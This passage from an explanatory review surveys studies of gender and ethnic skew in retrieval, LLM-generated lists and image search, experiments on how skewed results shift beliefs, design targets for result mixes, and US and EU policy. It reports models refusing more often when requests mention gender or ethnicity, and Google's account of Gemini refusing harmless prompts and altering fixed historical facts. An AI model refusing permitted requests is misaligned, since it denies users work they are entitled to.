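Zhang and colleagues also had each model screen its documents for bias before answering. With web pages and the embedding retriever, this cut Llama 3 8B's agreement from 25.0% to 4.2% and hardly changed its accuracy on a separate set of factual questions. Mistral's agreement rose from 39.6% to 42.6%, however, and screening is unlikely to work well when a model doesn't recognise bias in a document.

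The identity a user mentions can also affect retrieval. In *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025) asked three small models to classify texts as positive, negative or neutral, then added demographic details that should not have changed the answer. With these details added, the models failed up to a third of the consistency checks, and racial details caused the most failures. One possible cause is the retriever. Changing the text also changes its embedding, so the system may fetch different documents for the model to use.

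### Web search and requests for balance

Chatbot users can turn on web search, ask for a balanced list or, in some interfaces, raise the temperature, though they can't retrain the retriever. Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested these three options in their audit of physicist recommendations from 22 models.

One study tested web search on two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of names that matched real physicists stayed high, but the lists became less diverse by gender and ethnicity, and the scientists on them tended to have more similar careers. Parity with the publication record changed less, though it declined on some tasks. The researchers suggest that the web gives more visibility to senior scientists and those in developed countries. If so, fame would affect the lists through both the model's training and the pages it retrieves.

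Researchers asked all 22 models to list 100 physicists, varying how they asked for balance or diversity. Asking for equal representation by gender made the lists more diverse by gender, and asking for equal representation by ethnicity did the same for ethnicity. A general request for a diverse list reliably improved only gender diversity. All of these requests made the names less accurate.

Asking for only men had little effect on accuracy, while asking for only women lowered it more than any other gender request. Among the requests about ethnicity, asking for only Black physicists caused the largest drop. Models also refused more often when a request mentioned gender or ethnicity, and some produced answers calling it discriminatory to select people by whether their names sounded Black. A user looking for scientists missing from the default list can therefore get more invented names and more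 refusals than a user who accepts the default.

Raising the temperature changed the names from one list to the next but barely changed the mix of groups. In the earlier formula, a higher temperature moves two options, such as "woman" and "man", closer to 50%. But a model listing physicists chooses among many names. If 90 of the 100 names it might give belong to men, making all 100 equally likely still produces lists that average 90% men.

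With the Gemini models, adding web search to a request for balance increased diversity less than the request alone did, and the models produced usable lists less often. Searching the open web did not give the models usable information about the women missing from their lists.

### Does balance have to cost accuracy?

Espín-Noboa and Méndez found that none of these options improved both accuracy and parity. They call the conflict structural within their evaluation setting and doubt that users can resolve it with prompts and settings alone.

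The invented lists in the first section showed that some conflict between diversity and parity is unavoidable, but no similar arithmetic requires a balanced list to contain wrong names.

The errors probably have more to do with what the model has memorized. A model that could reliably name 300 men and 30 women in physics could fill a list of 100 with 80 men and 20 women, but a balanced list would need 50 women, so it would have to guess 20 of them. A balanced list of ten would need only five women, well within what it could name. The audit tested requests for balance only on lists of 100, where the shortage would cause the most errors.

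The audit's accuracy measure may also exaggerate the conflict. It counts a name as correct only if it matches an author in the American Physical Society's journals up to 2020, so a real physicist who publishes elsewhere, or whose first paper came later, counts as an error. The prompt did ask for authors in those journals, so such a name is a wrong answer, but it isn't an invented person. If women are more common among recent entrants to physics, balanced lists would have more real physicists marked as errors.

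Better accuracy can go together with a gender mix closer to the publication record. With the ordinary prompt, 93% of the names from DeepSeek V3.1 were real authors and its gender parity was 0.69, compared with 81% and 0.57 for Llama 3.1 405B. This doesn't show that DeepSeek could produce a balanced list without losing accuracy.

Espín-Noboa and Méndez suggest connecting models to structured databases of scholars. A system could then draw real women from the database instead of relying on the model's memory or on whoever is prominent on the web. Their web-search test provides little evidence of how well this would work, because a search engine ranks pages by different criteria.

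FARO is the closest test of that idea here, and it reduced relevance by varying amounts. Zhao and colleagues attribute the loss on the gender questions to a shortage of women's profiles among the candidates. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen lost even more relevance on the political questions, where the knowledge base was balanced but the model leaned strongly to one side. The loss of relevance from balancing therefore depends on how many suitable documents the collection holds and on how far they have to shift the model from its existing leaning.

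## Do skewed results change what people believe and whom they choose?

In experiments, people change their answers about who does a job right after looking at a page of pictures. In one set of experiments, they also changed whom they would hire. The effects are small for familiar jobs and much larger for jobs people know almost nothing about. There is much less evidence that the effects last or that they influence real employers.

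### Search results for unfamiliar jobs

Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, first audited Google Images. A research assistant searched for "person" from 37 countries, in each country's main language, and counted the women and men in the first 100 results. Three months later, a second assistant ran the search from 52 countries and found that men made up about 90% of the people shown in Hungary and Turkey, 50% in Iceland and Finland, and 30% in Belgium.

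Countries with more gender inequality, as measured by a World Economic Forum index, had more men in their results. The correlation was 0.47 in the first round and 0.50 in the second, so inequality accounted for about a quarter of the variation between countries. This doesn't establish that inequality caused the skew, since unequal countries may also differ in what people publish online. The figures for single countries also fluctuate, with a correlation of only 0.60 between the two rounds among countries measured in both.

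Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2024), in *Finding the white male*, made a similar comparison with a more exact baseline. They searched from 56 countries for the name of the national parliament plus the word "person". Women were about 29% of the people shown, while they hold 26.7% of parliamentary seats worldwide. Compared with each country's own parliament, women were significantly under-represented in 20 cases and over-represented in 21. The paper describes women as under-represented in these searches, which is true relative to the population but not, on average, relative to parliaments.

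Vlasceanu and Amodio tested how such results affect viewers by asking 130 adults in the United States about four old trades that few Americans would know much about: chandler, draper, peruker (a wig-maker) and lapidary (a gem-cutter). Participants first said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do each job. They then saw a mocked-up page of Google image results for it, in which either 90% or 50% of the people were men. Each trade was randomly assigned one of the two versions, so most participants saw both. Finally, they answered the first question again, said whom an employer would be more likely to hire, and chose between a male and a female applicant shown in photographs.

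The table shows how often participants answered "a woman". The figures in the second row come from the paper, and the others are approximations calculated from its test statistics.

| Question | Page with 90% men | Page with 50% men |
|---|---|---|
| Who is more likely to do this job? (before the page) | 36% | 39% |
| Who is more likely to do this job? (after the page) | 31% | 58% |
| Whom would an employer be more likely to hire? | 27% | 56% |
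| Which applicant do you choose? | 39% | 64% |

A difference of 25 percentage points in whom people choose is large for a single page of pictures. But most of the change in beliefs came from the balanced pages. The male-dominated pages changed participants' initial assumption only slightly, and the change was not significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that balanced results can weaken an assumption than that skewed results can create one.

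The balanced pages also led participants to choose the woman more than half the time, which wouldn't have happened if they had just copied the mix they saw. One possible reason is contrast. Someone who has just seen a page with nine men for every woman may find a balanced page strikingly female. Participants may also have guessed what the study was about and felt that the woman was the right choice. The researchers didn't ask for a hiring choice before showing the pages, so we don't know how many participants would have picked the woman anyway.

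Two further experiments, with 137 and 128 people, compared pages showing 90% men with pages showing 70% women. In the first of these, the male-dominated pages did significantly lower the share of "a woman" answers, by about 11 percentage points, while the pages with mostly women raised it by about 32 points. In the second, participants who saw mostly women were about 33 points more likely to choose the female applicant. The three experiments had 395 participants in total.

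Vlasceanu and Amodio estimate that changed beliefs about who does the job account for about two thirds of the effect on hiring choices in the first experiment. That estimate is less certain than the effect itself, because participants stated their belief shortly before they chose, and some may have picked an applicant to match the answer they had just given.

### Searching for pictures instead of text

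In *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues studied 3,495 social categories, including occupations such as "nurse" and roles such as "neighbour". They collected Google's top 100 images for each and had 6,392 people label the gender of the faces. They then measured how strongly Google News text associated the same words with women or men.

On a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), the images averaged 0.14, which corresponds to 57% men, and the text averaged 0.03. The text score can't be converted to a share of men, because it measures how much closer a category's embedding lies to words such as "he" than to words such as "she". The researchers then stretched the text scores so that the most female and most male categories reached −1 and 1. The finding that the male bias was over four times as strong in images therefore compares two different kinds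 of measurement, although the paper reports similar results with other ways of scaling.

A comparison with the US workforce is easier to interpret. Across 685 occupations, the average was 0.15 in the images and 0.08 in the employment figures, so women were 42.5% of the people shown and 46% of the workers. Women's odds of appearing in the images were about 0.87 times their odds in the workforce, a smaller shift than in the three earlier audits of Google.

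Bri and Bayer (2024), in *Images on Wikipedia "amplify gender bias"*, found a problem with one of the original paper's replications. The original paper describes a text collection as Wikipedia, but the collection's documentation lists it as a mixture of Wikipedia and Gigaword, a news archive that seems to supply most of the words. The original paper's conclusions about Wikipedia's text may therefore be wrong. The error doesn't affect the main comparison, which used Google News.

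For the experiment, Guilbeault and colleagues recruited a nationally representative sample of 450 Americans, of whom 423 finished. Each participant was given 22 occupations from a list of 54 that included immunologists, harpists and chief executives. One group searched Google Images and uploaded a picture of someone in each occupation, while a second searched Google News and uploaded a written description. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. After each upload, participants rated which gender they associated with an occupation, again from −1 to 1.

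The average strength of these associations, whether towards women or men, was 0.06 higher in the image group than in either of the other groups. If we read the scale as men's share minus women's share, 0.06 equals 3 percentage points, about as small as the effect in Kay and colleagues' viewer experiment. The difference was much larger for some occupations. For example, the average rating for "model" was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group.

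This experiment compares pictures with text, not skewed results with balanced ones, because participants picked their own pictures from whatever Google returned. Almost any photograph of a worker shows a gender, which a written description can leave out. So even a search engine with representative results might strengthen people's associations if each user looked closely at only one picture.

A stronger association between a gender and an occupation is also sometimes accurate. Most nurses are women, yet the outcome measure would count a shift towards that view as more bias. The paper shows that the pictures made gender more prominent in people's minds, but not that their beliefs about the workforce became less accurate.

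### What lasted for three days?

The finding that the effect lasted three days, often mentioned in news coverage of this experiment, comes from a different test, which participants took after the search task. This implicit association test times how quickly people sort words into pairs of categories. People who sort faster when men are paired with science and women with the liberal arts score higher for implicit bias.

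Immediately after the searches, the image group scored significantly higher than the control group but not significantly higher than the text group. Three days later, the image group was still the only one that scored significantly higher than the control group. The researchers call these results suggestive because the scores varied more between their studies than people's stated associations did. Bri and Bayer add that psychologists dispute the test's reliability and validity, and that priming effects of this kind may not replicate.

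The test also measures a general link between men and science, so it cannot show whether participants who had uploaded a picture of a woman playing the harp still rated harpists as more female on the third day. The stated associations are the stronger evidence, but the researchers collected them within moments of each upload.

The researchers did repeat the immediate result. Their published experiment replicated their earlier one, which had a nearly identical design but no control group.

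### Women who look younger than they are

A set of pictures can match the gender balance of the workforce and still show unusually young women. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examined almost 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, the film database IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Women were younger than men on average in every collection. People or software guessed some of the ages from faces, but for celebrities the researchers used dates of birth and found that women were on average 6.5 years younger than men on IMDb, 5.4 years younger in Google Images and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia.

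US employment figures show no clear age difference between working women and men. Celebrities are not representative of the workforce, though, and film studios may in fact employ younger women, so the comparison for ordinary occupations matters most. The researchers matched 867 of Google's categories to five broad industries. In sales, production and services, women were older than men in the employment figures for every year examined, but younger in Google's pictures.

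The United States doesn't publish ages by gender for individual occupations, so the comparison is rough. Google's average for an industry counts every occupation equally, while the employment figures count every worker, so a few large occupations with many older women could explain part of the difference. The researchers also found a wider age gap in occupations with higher status and pay, but the correlations were about 0.1, so status and pay each accounted for only about 1% of the variation.

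They then ran an experiment much like the earlier one, with 500 Americans, of whom 459 finished. One group uploaded pictures of people in various occupations and then estimated the average age of people in each. A control group uploaded pictures of unrelated things and estimated the same ages. The paper reports several differences:

| Comparison | Difference in estimated age |
|---|---|
| People who uploaded a woman and people who uploaded a man | 5.46 years lower |
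| People who uploaded a woman and the control group | 1.75 years lower |
| People who uploaded a man and the control group | 0.64 years higher |
| Control participants who thought an occupation mostly female and those who thought it mostly male | 2.15 years lower |
| How much wider that gap was in the image group | 0.84 years |

The first figure can't be the causal effect of Google's image search, because participants chose which picture to upload. Someone who imagines singers as young women may be more likely both to pick a picture of a woman and to give a low age, and would have given a low age without searching Google. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Online images and texts portray women as less experienced than men* (2025) nevertheless treats the figure as causal.

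The last two rows deal with this problem better. People who had seen no pictures of workers already gave lower ages for jobs they thought of as female. In the image group, the gap between jobs illustrated with a woman and jobs illustrated with a man was ten months wider than that. This estimate is weaker than a randomised comparison because it compares a picture someone uploaded with a belief someone stated, but it is a much better guide to the effect of the search than 5.46 years.

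The evidence on hiring is weaker still. According to the paper's abstract, searching for images amplifies bias in hiring preferences, but the researchers asked only the control group for the ideal age of a new employee. Across the 54 occupations, participants gave lower ideal ages for jobs they associated with women (a correlation of 0.58). The jobs range from fashion models and professional dancers to chief executives and professors, so differences between the jobs themselves could explain much of the correlation. The image group did rate its willingness to hire the people pictured, and according to the paper its conclusions hold for those ratings, but real photographs also differ in clothing, expression and setting, which could affect the ratings.

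### ChatGPT's résumés

The same paper tests whether a hiring tool would repeat the association between women and youth. In June 2024, the researchers had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write nearly 40,000 résumés for the 54 occupations. Most requests included one of 32 names, half women's and half men's, matched for familiarity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. The applicants ChatGPT invented for women's names were 1.6 years younger than those for men's names, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience.

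ChatGPT then scored each résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants got higher scores, and each additional year of age raised a man's score by 0.04 points more than a woman's, a difference of 1.2 points over 30 years. Older men got the highest scores, but young women scored higher than young men.

This difference is small on a 100-point scale, though a high cut-off for interviews could enlarge its effect. The model may also have given higher scores for experience rather than age, since older applicants' résumés usually list more experience and the reported analysis held only occupation and name constant. The résumé tests described earlier found that models differ in which groups they favour, so these results may not apply to newer models.

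No people took part in this test. It shows that a language model can reproduce the association when it writes and scores résumés, which could affect whom an employer chooses without changing anyone's beliefs.

### Pictures that go against the stereotype

Pictures can also weaken an expectation, as the mostly female pages in Vlasceanu and Amodio's experiments did for unfamiliar trades. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) tested whether this holds for better-known groups and added a comparison with people who saw no pictures.

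In one of the four experiments, participants saw six generated pictures of an accountant, a mathematician or a tailor. The stereotyped set showed six men, while the inclusive set showed three men and three women. Participants then estimated what percentage of people in that occupation in the United States are men. The other experiments asked what percentage of chefs, dietitians or journalists are White, how many Middle Eastern men have beards, and how many Middle Eastern women cover their heads. For each question, another 135 people answered without seeing any pictures.

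Inclusive pictures lowered the estimates in all four experiments, and stereotyped pictures raised them in all but the one about White workers. Participants in that experiment may have already expected most chefs, dietitians and journalists to be White. Labelling the pictures as an artist's work instead of an AI's made no significant difference, so a notice that a picture is AI-generated may do little to reduce its influence.

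The paper calls a lower estimate less biased, but it could also be less accurate, because a system that moves people's beliefs away from a stereotype can move them past the true figure. The inclusive pictures of chefs showed six people of six races, only one of them White. White workers are a majority in most US occupations, so a viewer who took those pictures as a guide to the workforce would estimate a share of White workers well below the actual one.

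Text can also challenge stereotypes, but there is less evidence on whether this changes beliefs. In *Challenging Negative Gender Stereotypes* (2024), 75 people rated 220 replies that ChatGPT wrote to common stereotypes about women and men. The most promising replies gave facts that contradicted the stereotype or pointed out that anyone can have the trait. Participants judged how effective the replies would be, but the study didn't test whether the replies changed anyone's mind.

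### From a changed answer to an entrenched expectation

For search engines to entrench stereotypes, the change seen in these experiments would have to last, or later searches would have to renew it, and it would have to survive what people learn from other sources. Researchers and journalists often conclude from the experiments that search engines do entrench stereotypes.

The 7% weight that viewers gave to the pictures in Kay and colleagues' experiment offers a way to estimate what repeated searches could do. If the rest of each new estimate comes from the old one, then:

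new estimate = 0.93 × old estimate + 0.07 × share in the pictures

Someone who correctly believes that women make up half of an occupation might see 43.5% women in every search, the typical result in Kay and colleagues' audit. One search would lower their estimate by about half a percentage point, and ten would lower it by 3.4 points. The total drop could never exceed 6.5 points, however many searches they made, because the estimate can't fall below the share shown in the pictures.

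This assumes that people forget nothing between searches and learn nothing about the occupation elsewhere. Meeting women who do the job would raise their estimate again. If people simply average what they see, the usual skew in occupational searches could therefore sustain only a fairly small error, but a more extreme skew could sustain a much larger one. When Stable Diffusion shows one woman among ten engineers, a regular user who averages in this way would move towards an estimate of 10%.

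The size of the skew in an experiment therefore matters a great deal. Vlasceanu and Amodio took their 90% figure from searches for "person" in the countries with the most male results, and applied it to occupations. Most searches for occupations return results much closer to the workforce's actual gender mix. The researchers also chose trades that participants knew almost nothing about, to isolate the effect of the pictures. This probably made the effect much larger than it would be for nurses or engineers.

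Some direct evidence suggests that an AI's influence builds up with repetition. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw the answer of an AI that leaned towards "sad". Participants answered "sad" 51% of the time in their first block of trials with the AI and 61% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the AI's answer for the same faces, so they weren't copying it. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such increase.

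The study tested judgements of unclear differences in mood within one session, so its results may not apply to beliefs about engineers or last beyond the session. But it helps address another concern about these experiments, that participants guess what the researchers want and respond accordingly. In a related task, a biased algorithm and an accurate one influenced people's judgements equally, yet participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. They underestimated the biased algorithm's influence, so they were less likely to be following it just to please the researchers.

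The picture experiments are more exposed to that problem. Vlasceanu and Amodio mixed their question about gender with others about age, salary, friendliness and intelligence, but they asked it twice within one short survey. In AlDahoul and colleagues' experiments on occupations, participants had to name the perceived race and gender of each person pictured before giving their estimates, which made the topic obvious. A stronger test would be to ask participants about the occupations weeks later, in a survey with no obvious connection to the pictures.

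The effect of beliefs on choices is harder to test. In the hiring task, participants saw two photographs and had no information about skills or experience, and a bad choice had no consequences for them. Gender was one of the few things they could base a choice on. An employer who has read both applications has many other reasons to prefer one candidate, so a vague expectation about who usually does the job should have less influence. It could still matter earlier, for example when someone decides whether to apply.

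Skewed search results could also affect how people vote. In two experiments by Rohrbach and colleagues, voters who saw Google results with too few women or non-white politicians underestimated these groups' share of seats by roughly 10 percentage points. Further analysis suggested that this also made such politicians seem less electable. A voter with no prejudice against women might then support a man because other voters seem unlikely to elect a woman, which political scientists call strategic discrimination. These findings extend the evidence that exposure shapes expectations beyond studies of jobs, though perceived electability is a survey response rather than a vote.

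The evidence from actual votes is weaker. In the same team's Swiss election audit, described earlier, the share of women in the images shown for a candidate did not predict votes. This tests the effect only indirectly, because one candidate's images may have little effect on a voter's general idea of who holds office. An experiment on real decisions could randomly assign jobseekers or recruiters to see skewed or representative results for several months, then compare which jobs they applied for or whom they interviewed.

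## What mix of people should a system show?

Every page of results shows some mix of people, so designers choose one even if they never think about it. Auditors can measure how far a page is from a target, but they can't determine which target is right by measuring.

### Five targets for one query

Imagine that a search for "engineer" returns 20 pictures, each of one person. In this invented country, women are 10% of the engineers in the available records, 20% of working engineers and half of the population. The country has four ethnic groups, and one small minority makes up 5% of the engineers in the records, 10% of working engineers and 15% of the population. Five possible targets give these pages:

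| Target | Women among the 20 | Members of the minority among the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Match the relevant records | 2 | 1 |
| Match today's engineers | 4 | 2 |
| Match the general population | 10 | 3 |
| Show groups equally | 10 | 5 |
| Lean against the stereotype | 14 | 8 |

**A system could match its records**, showing each group in the same proportion as it appears there. This needs no outside statistics, and the operator doesn't have to decide which groups deserve more attention. It would improve many systems, because a high cut-off tends to push a group below its share of the records. But a male engineer in this country is 2.25 times as likely as a female one to be in the records, and a page that matches the records reproduces that gap. Oesterling, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2024) warn more generally in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval* that a biased reference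 population leads to biased results.

**Matching today's engineers** would put four women on the page. This gives viewers an accurate idea of the profession, and anyone can check it against employment figures. But exclusion may be part of the reason women make up 20% of engineers rather than 50%. In the experiment by Metaxa and colleagues, the mix of people in search results affected whether viewers thought they would belong in an occupation. Matching the current share could therefore discourage some women who would otherwise have become engineers and raised it.

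**Matching the general population** is the natural choice for a query such as "person". A publisher of schoolbooks might want it for "engineer" too, because its readers are the general population. But the results would misrepresent who works in the profession. Under the earlier rule, in which each page has a 7% weight in a viewer's next estimate, someone who correctly believes that 20% of engineers are women would believe about 35% after ten such pages, if they learned nothing elsewhere. Small groups would also stay nearly invisible, since a group that is 1% of the population would appear about once in every five pages.

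**Showing groups equally** keeps small groups from vanishing and doesn't require a census. However, the result depends on how people are divided into groups. If the designer split the largest ethnic group in two, the minority's share would drop from five pictures to four, even though the country's population hadn't changed.

**Leaning against the stereotype** makes most sense when viewers' beliefs are more skewed than the facts. If someone thinks 10% of engineers are women, then by the same 7% rule, ten pages that matched the profession would raise their estimate to only about 15%, while three pages with 14 women each would raise it to about 22%, close to the true 20%. After ten of those pages it would be about 41%, further from the truth than at the start. A designer would therefore have to know what viewers believe and when to stop. No statistic determines how far to lean, so the 14 and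 the 8 in the table are matters of judgement.

### Preserving or transforming inequality

Urchs and colleagues use a distinction that Wachter and colleagues drew in 2021 between "bias-preserving" and "bias-transforming" approaches. A bias-preserving approach aims at formal equality and reflects the world as accurately as possible without adding new skew. A bias-transforming approach aims at substantive equality and tries to reduce an existing inequality instead of copying it. For example, a lender takes the bias-transforming approach if it treats the gender pay gap as no fault of the applicant and corrects women's incomes for it before deciding on a loan.

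Showing a mix of people that matches today's engineers is bias-preserving. Showing equal shares or a mix that counters the stereotype is bias-transforming, and so is matching the general population when the query is about a job. Matching the records fits neither category well, because it preserves the gaps in the records as well as those in the world.

Urchs and colleagues chose the preserving standard for their audit of German professors. They argue that a transforming approach needs a "perfect world" as its benchmark, and that cultures disagree about what that world would look like. No dataset could measure it even if cultures agreed.

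This is a good reason to distrust precise ideal shares, but the preserving approach also involves a value judgement, because someone has to choose the reference population. Its real advantage is that outsiders can check whether a system follows it. Designers can still judge that one page is worse than another without defining a perfect world. For example, they can use Engelmann and Susser's test of whether a depiction diminishes people's ability to take part in society as equals, which doesn't require an ideal percentage.

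### Closeness to a target, and finding oneself in the results

A page of results can match its target mix of people and still portray them badly. *Diversity and Inclusion Metrics in Subset Selection* (Mitchell, Baker and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposes two scores for a set of results. Diversity measures how closely the results match a target mix of groups that differ in social power, such as genders or races. Inclusion measures how well the results represent a particular user.

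The diversity score has two steps. For each group *a*, the designer sets a lower bound *l* and an upper bound *u* on its share, and then combines the groups' scores:

presence(a) = f(share of a, l, u)

diversity = g(presence of every group)

In the simplest version, presence is 1 if the group's share reaches the lower bound and 0 if it doesn't. The function g can be the average, the minimum or the maximum. If the lower bounds for the engineer page are 20% women and 10% members of the minority, a page with four women and nobody from the minority has presence scores of 1 and 0. Its diversity is 0.5 by the average and 0 by the minimum.

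All five targets fit this formula because the designer chooses the bounds. The formula therefore makes the target explicit but doesn't determine which one to use. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that experts and a broad range of users consider the choice of bounds.

For inclusion, each person or object in a result gets a relevance score from 0 to 1 and a representativeness score from −1 to 1. The representativeness score is positive when the item fits the user and negative when the user would find it stereotypical. In the simplest case:

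inclusion = relevance × representativeness

The paper's worked example is a 70-year-old woman with very dark skin (type 6 on a six-type scale) who searches for "scientist". Three pictures are equally relevant, and the system can show her two:

| Picture | Gender | Skin | Age | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 31, skin type 5 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Woman of 23, skin type 4 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
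| Woman of 47, skin type 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

A system that maximises the average score picks the women aged 31 and 47. One that maximises the lowest score picks the women aged 31 and 23, because the 47-year-old's skin tone is the poorest match in the table. Both pairs suit this user fairly well, but neither is diverse by gender.

The reverse can happen too, as in Google's results for "construction worker". Mitchell and colleagues show a set of pictures for the same query that includes several genders, but the men are working on modern sites while the women appear as toys, in clip art or in nostalgic historical images.

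To test the two ideas, the researchers made sets of stock pictures for eight occupations, and designed each set to be diverse, inclusive, both or neither. Crowd workers compared pairs of sets and chose the one that was more diverse or more inclusive in terms of gender or skin tone. After filtering, 491 responses remained. Workers chose sets designed to be both diverse and inclusive most often on both questions, and sets designed to be neither least often.

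The evidence that people distinguish diversity from inclusion is weaker. Raters found the sets designed to be only inclusive more inclusive than diverse, as intended, but they found the same of the sets designed to be only diverse, though by a smaller margin. Men tended to rate the only-diverse sets as more inclusive than diverse, while women tended to rate them equally on both. Since the survey asked people to apply two words, it can't show which page they would want when they search.

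Unlike diversity, inclusion also requires the system to know something about the user. Mitchell and colleagues imagine users choosing to store such details, or designers scoring results for a list of characteristics at risk of unfair treatment. If a system tailored pages to each user, women might see mostly female engineers and men mostly male ones, so everyone would feel represented but the men's stereotypes would not change.

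Either score can miss combined groups. In another of the paper's examples, a Black woman searches for films, and half the results star Black men and half star white women. The results are balanced by race and by gender, but none of the films stars a Black woman. If the target includes more combinations, there are soon too many to fit on the page. Two genders, four ethnic groups and three age bands make 24 combinations, more than the 20 pictures on the page.

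### Fixed facts, typical members and open examples

The right target also depends on the question. A request for a picture of the men who signed the US Declaration of Independence has a fixed answer, which no target mix should alter. "What does a typical engineer look like?" is about a real distribution, so the only accurate target is to match today's engineers, although a sentence with the percentage would answer better than any single picture. "Show me some engineers" is a request for examples. Engineers of every group exist, so many mixes would be truthful, and the choice among the five targets is open.

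Google confused these cases in February 2024, when it added pictures of people to its Gemini chatbot. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reported that the tool produced images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparently refused some requests for images of white people. Google paused the feature on 22 February, according to Morris's *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (2024).

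The next day, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) gave the company's account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google's users live all over the world, so someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want a range of people. Someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range, but the tuning failed to account for requests where a range is wrong. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts.

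Raghavan's account shows that a target reasonable for dog walkers was also applied to requests about the past, where the makeup of the group was already settled. He doesn't describe the tuning itself, so his account doesn't explain why it missed these cases. Apart from the inaccuracy, showing a racially mixed unit of Nazi soldiers was unjust because it hid who was excluded and persecuted.

Some requests fall between these types. "A pope" names nobody in particular, yet every pope has been a man. "A scientist in 1900" could be a man or a woman. The accurate reference population is everyone who did science in 1900, including women whom journals and encyclopaedias neglected, rather than today's scientists or the famous names of the period. Nobody knows that population's exact makeup, so a designer can rule out some results pages as false but can't calculate the correct mix.

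### Does correcting a skew distort the truth?

In July 2025 President Trump made the objection official in Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order condemns diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) in AI for putting preferred outcomes ahead of truth, and its definition of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". Its main example is a model, evidently Gemini, that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the US Founding Fathers.

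The objection is right about fixed facts, as Google conceded. It has less force against a search engine that moves a photograph of a real woman engineer up the page, because nothing in the photograph is false. But the page as a whole can mislead viewers if they read it as a survey of the profession, and the experiments in the previous section suggest that they do read it that way to a small degree.

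Google's image results for chief executives showed a smaller share of women than actually held the job, so showing more women would have made the page more accurate until the two shares matched. Going further would have made it less accurate. The objection that correction misrepresents reality is therefore an argument for matching the present population of a role, and it counts against an uncorrected page as much as against one with equal numbers of men and women.

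Another problem with the word "manipulation" is that language models have no natural, untouched output to manipulate. Ordinary post-training changes how many women appear in generated stories.

Users can still fairly object when a system hides the mix it aims for. A user who asks for engineers and gets ten women out of 20 can't tell whether the mix reflects the profession or a policy. Designers could state the target or let users choose it.

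### US federal purchasing rules

The order applies to federal purchasing and explicitly leaves the private market mostly alone. Agencies may buy only large language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must prioritise historical accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). A disclosed target for the mix of people therefore looks easier to defend than a hidden one, though the order doesn't address such targets.

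On 11 December 2025, the budget director issued the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which requires agencies to put both principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Agencies must ask vendors for a usage policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

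The guidance sets no share for any group and no test for historical pictures. Agencies must follow it when they buy language models, but only "where practicable" for image generators, even though an image generator prompted the complaint. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) described the guidance as more like ordinary rules for high-risk contracts than the order is. Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

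The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's shared purchasing, has since softened its own contract clause. The June 2026 draft was stricter than the March one and required contractors to ensure that their systems complied with the principles, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The final version mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on ideological judgements, as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factually. The government can still test for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time.

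The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A day later the Pentagon issued contract templates for the two principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory there, but each branch can adapt the language. A vendor can therefore face different wording from different buyers, and none of it specifies how many women should appear among 20 engineers.

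### The EU's rules on data

The EU's AI Act regulates the data behind a system more than the mix it shows. Article 10 requires developers of "high-risk" systems to use data that is sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, and to look for and reduce harmful biases. High-risk systems include tools for sorting job applicants but not ordinary image search. The Article 10 duties aren't yet in force for many systems, because amendments published in July 2026 moved the deadlines to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

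The same amendments, in the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), make it easier to find out who is missing. EU privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. The AI Act already let developers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, and a new Article 4a extends this to developers and users of all AI systems and models when the bias is likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The text singles out cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, the feedback loop described earlier.

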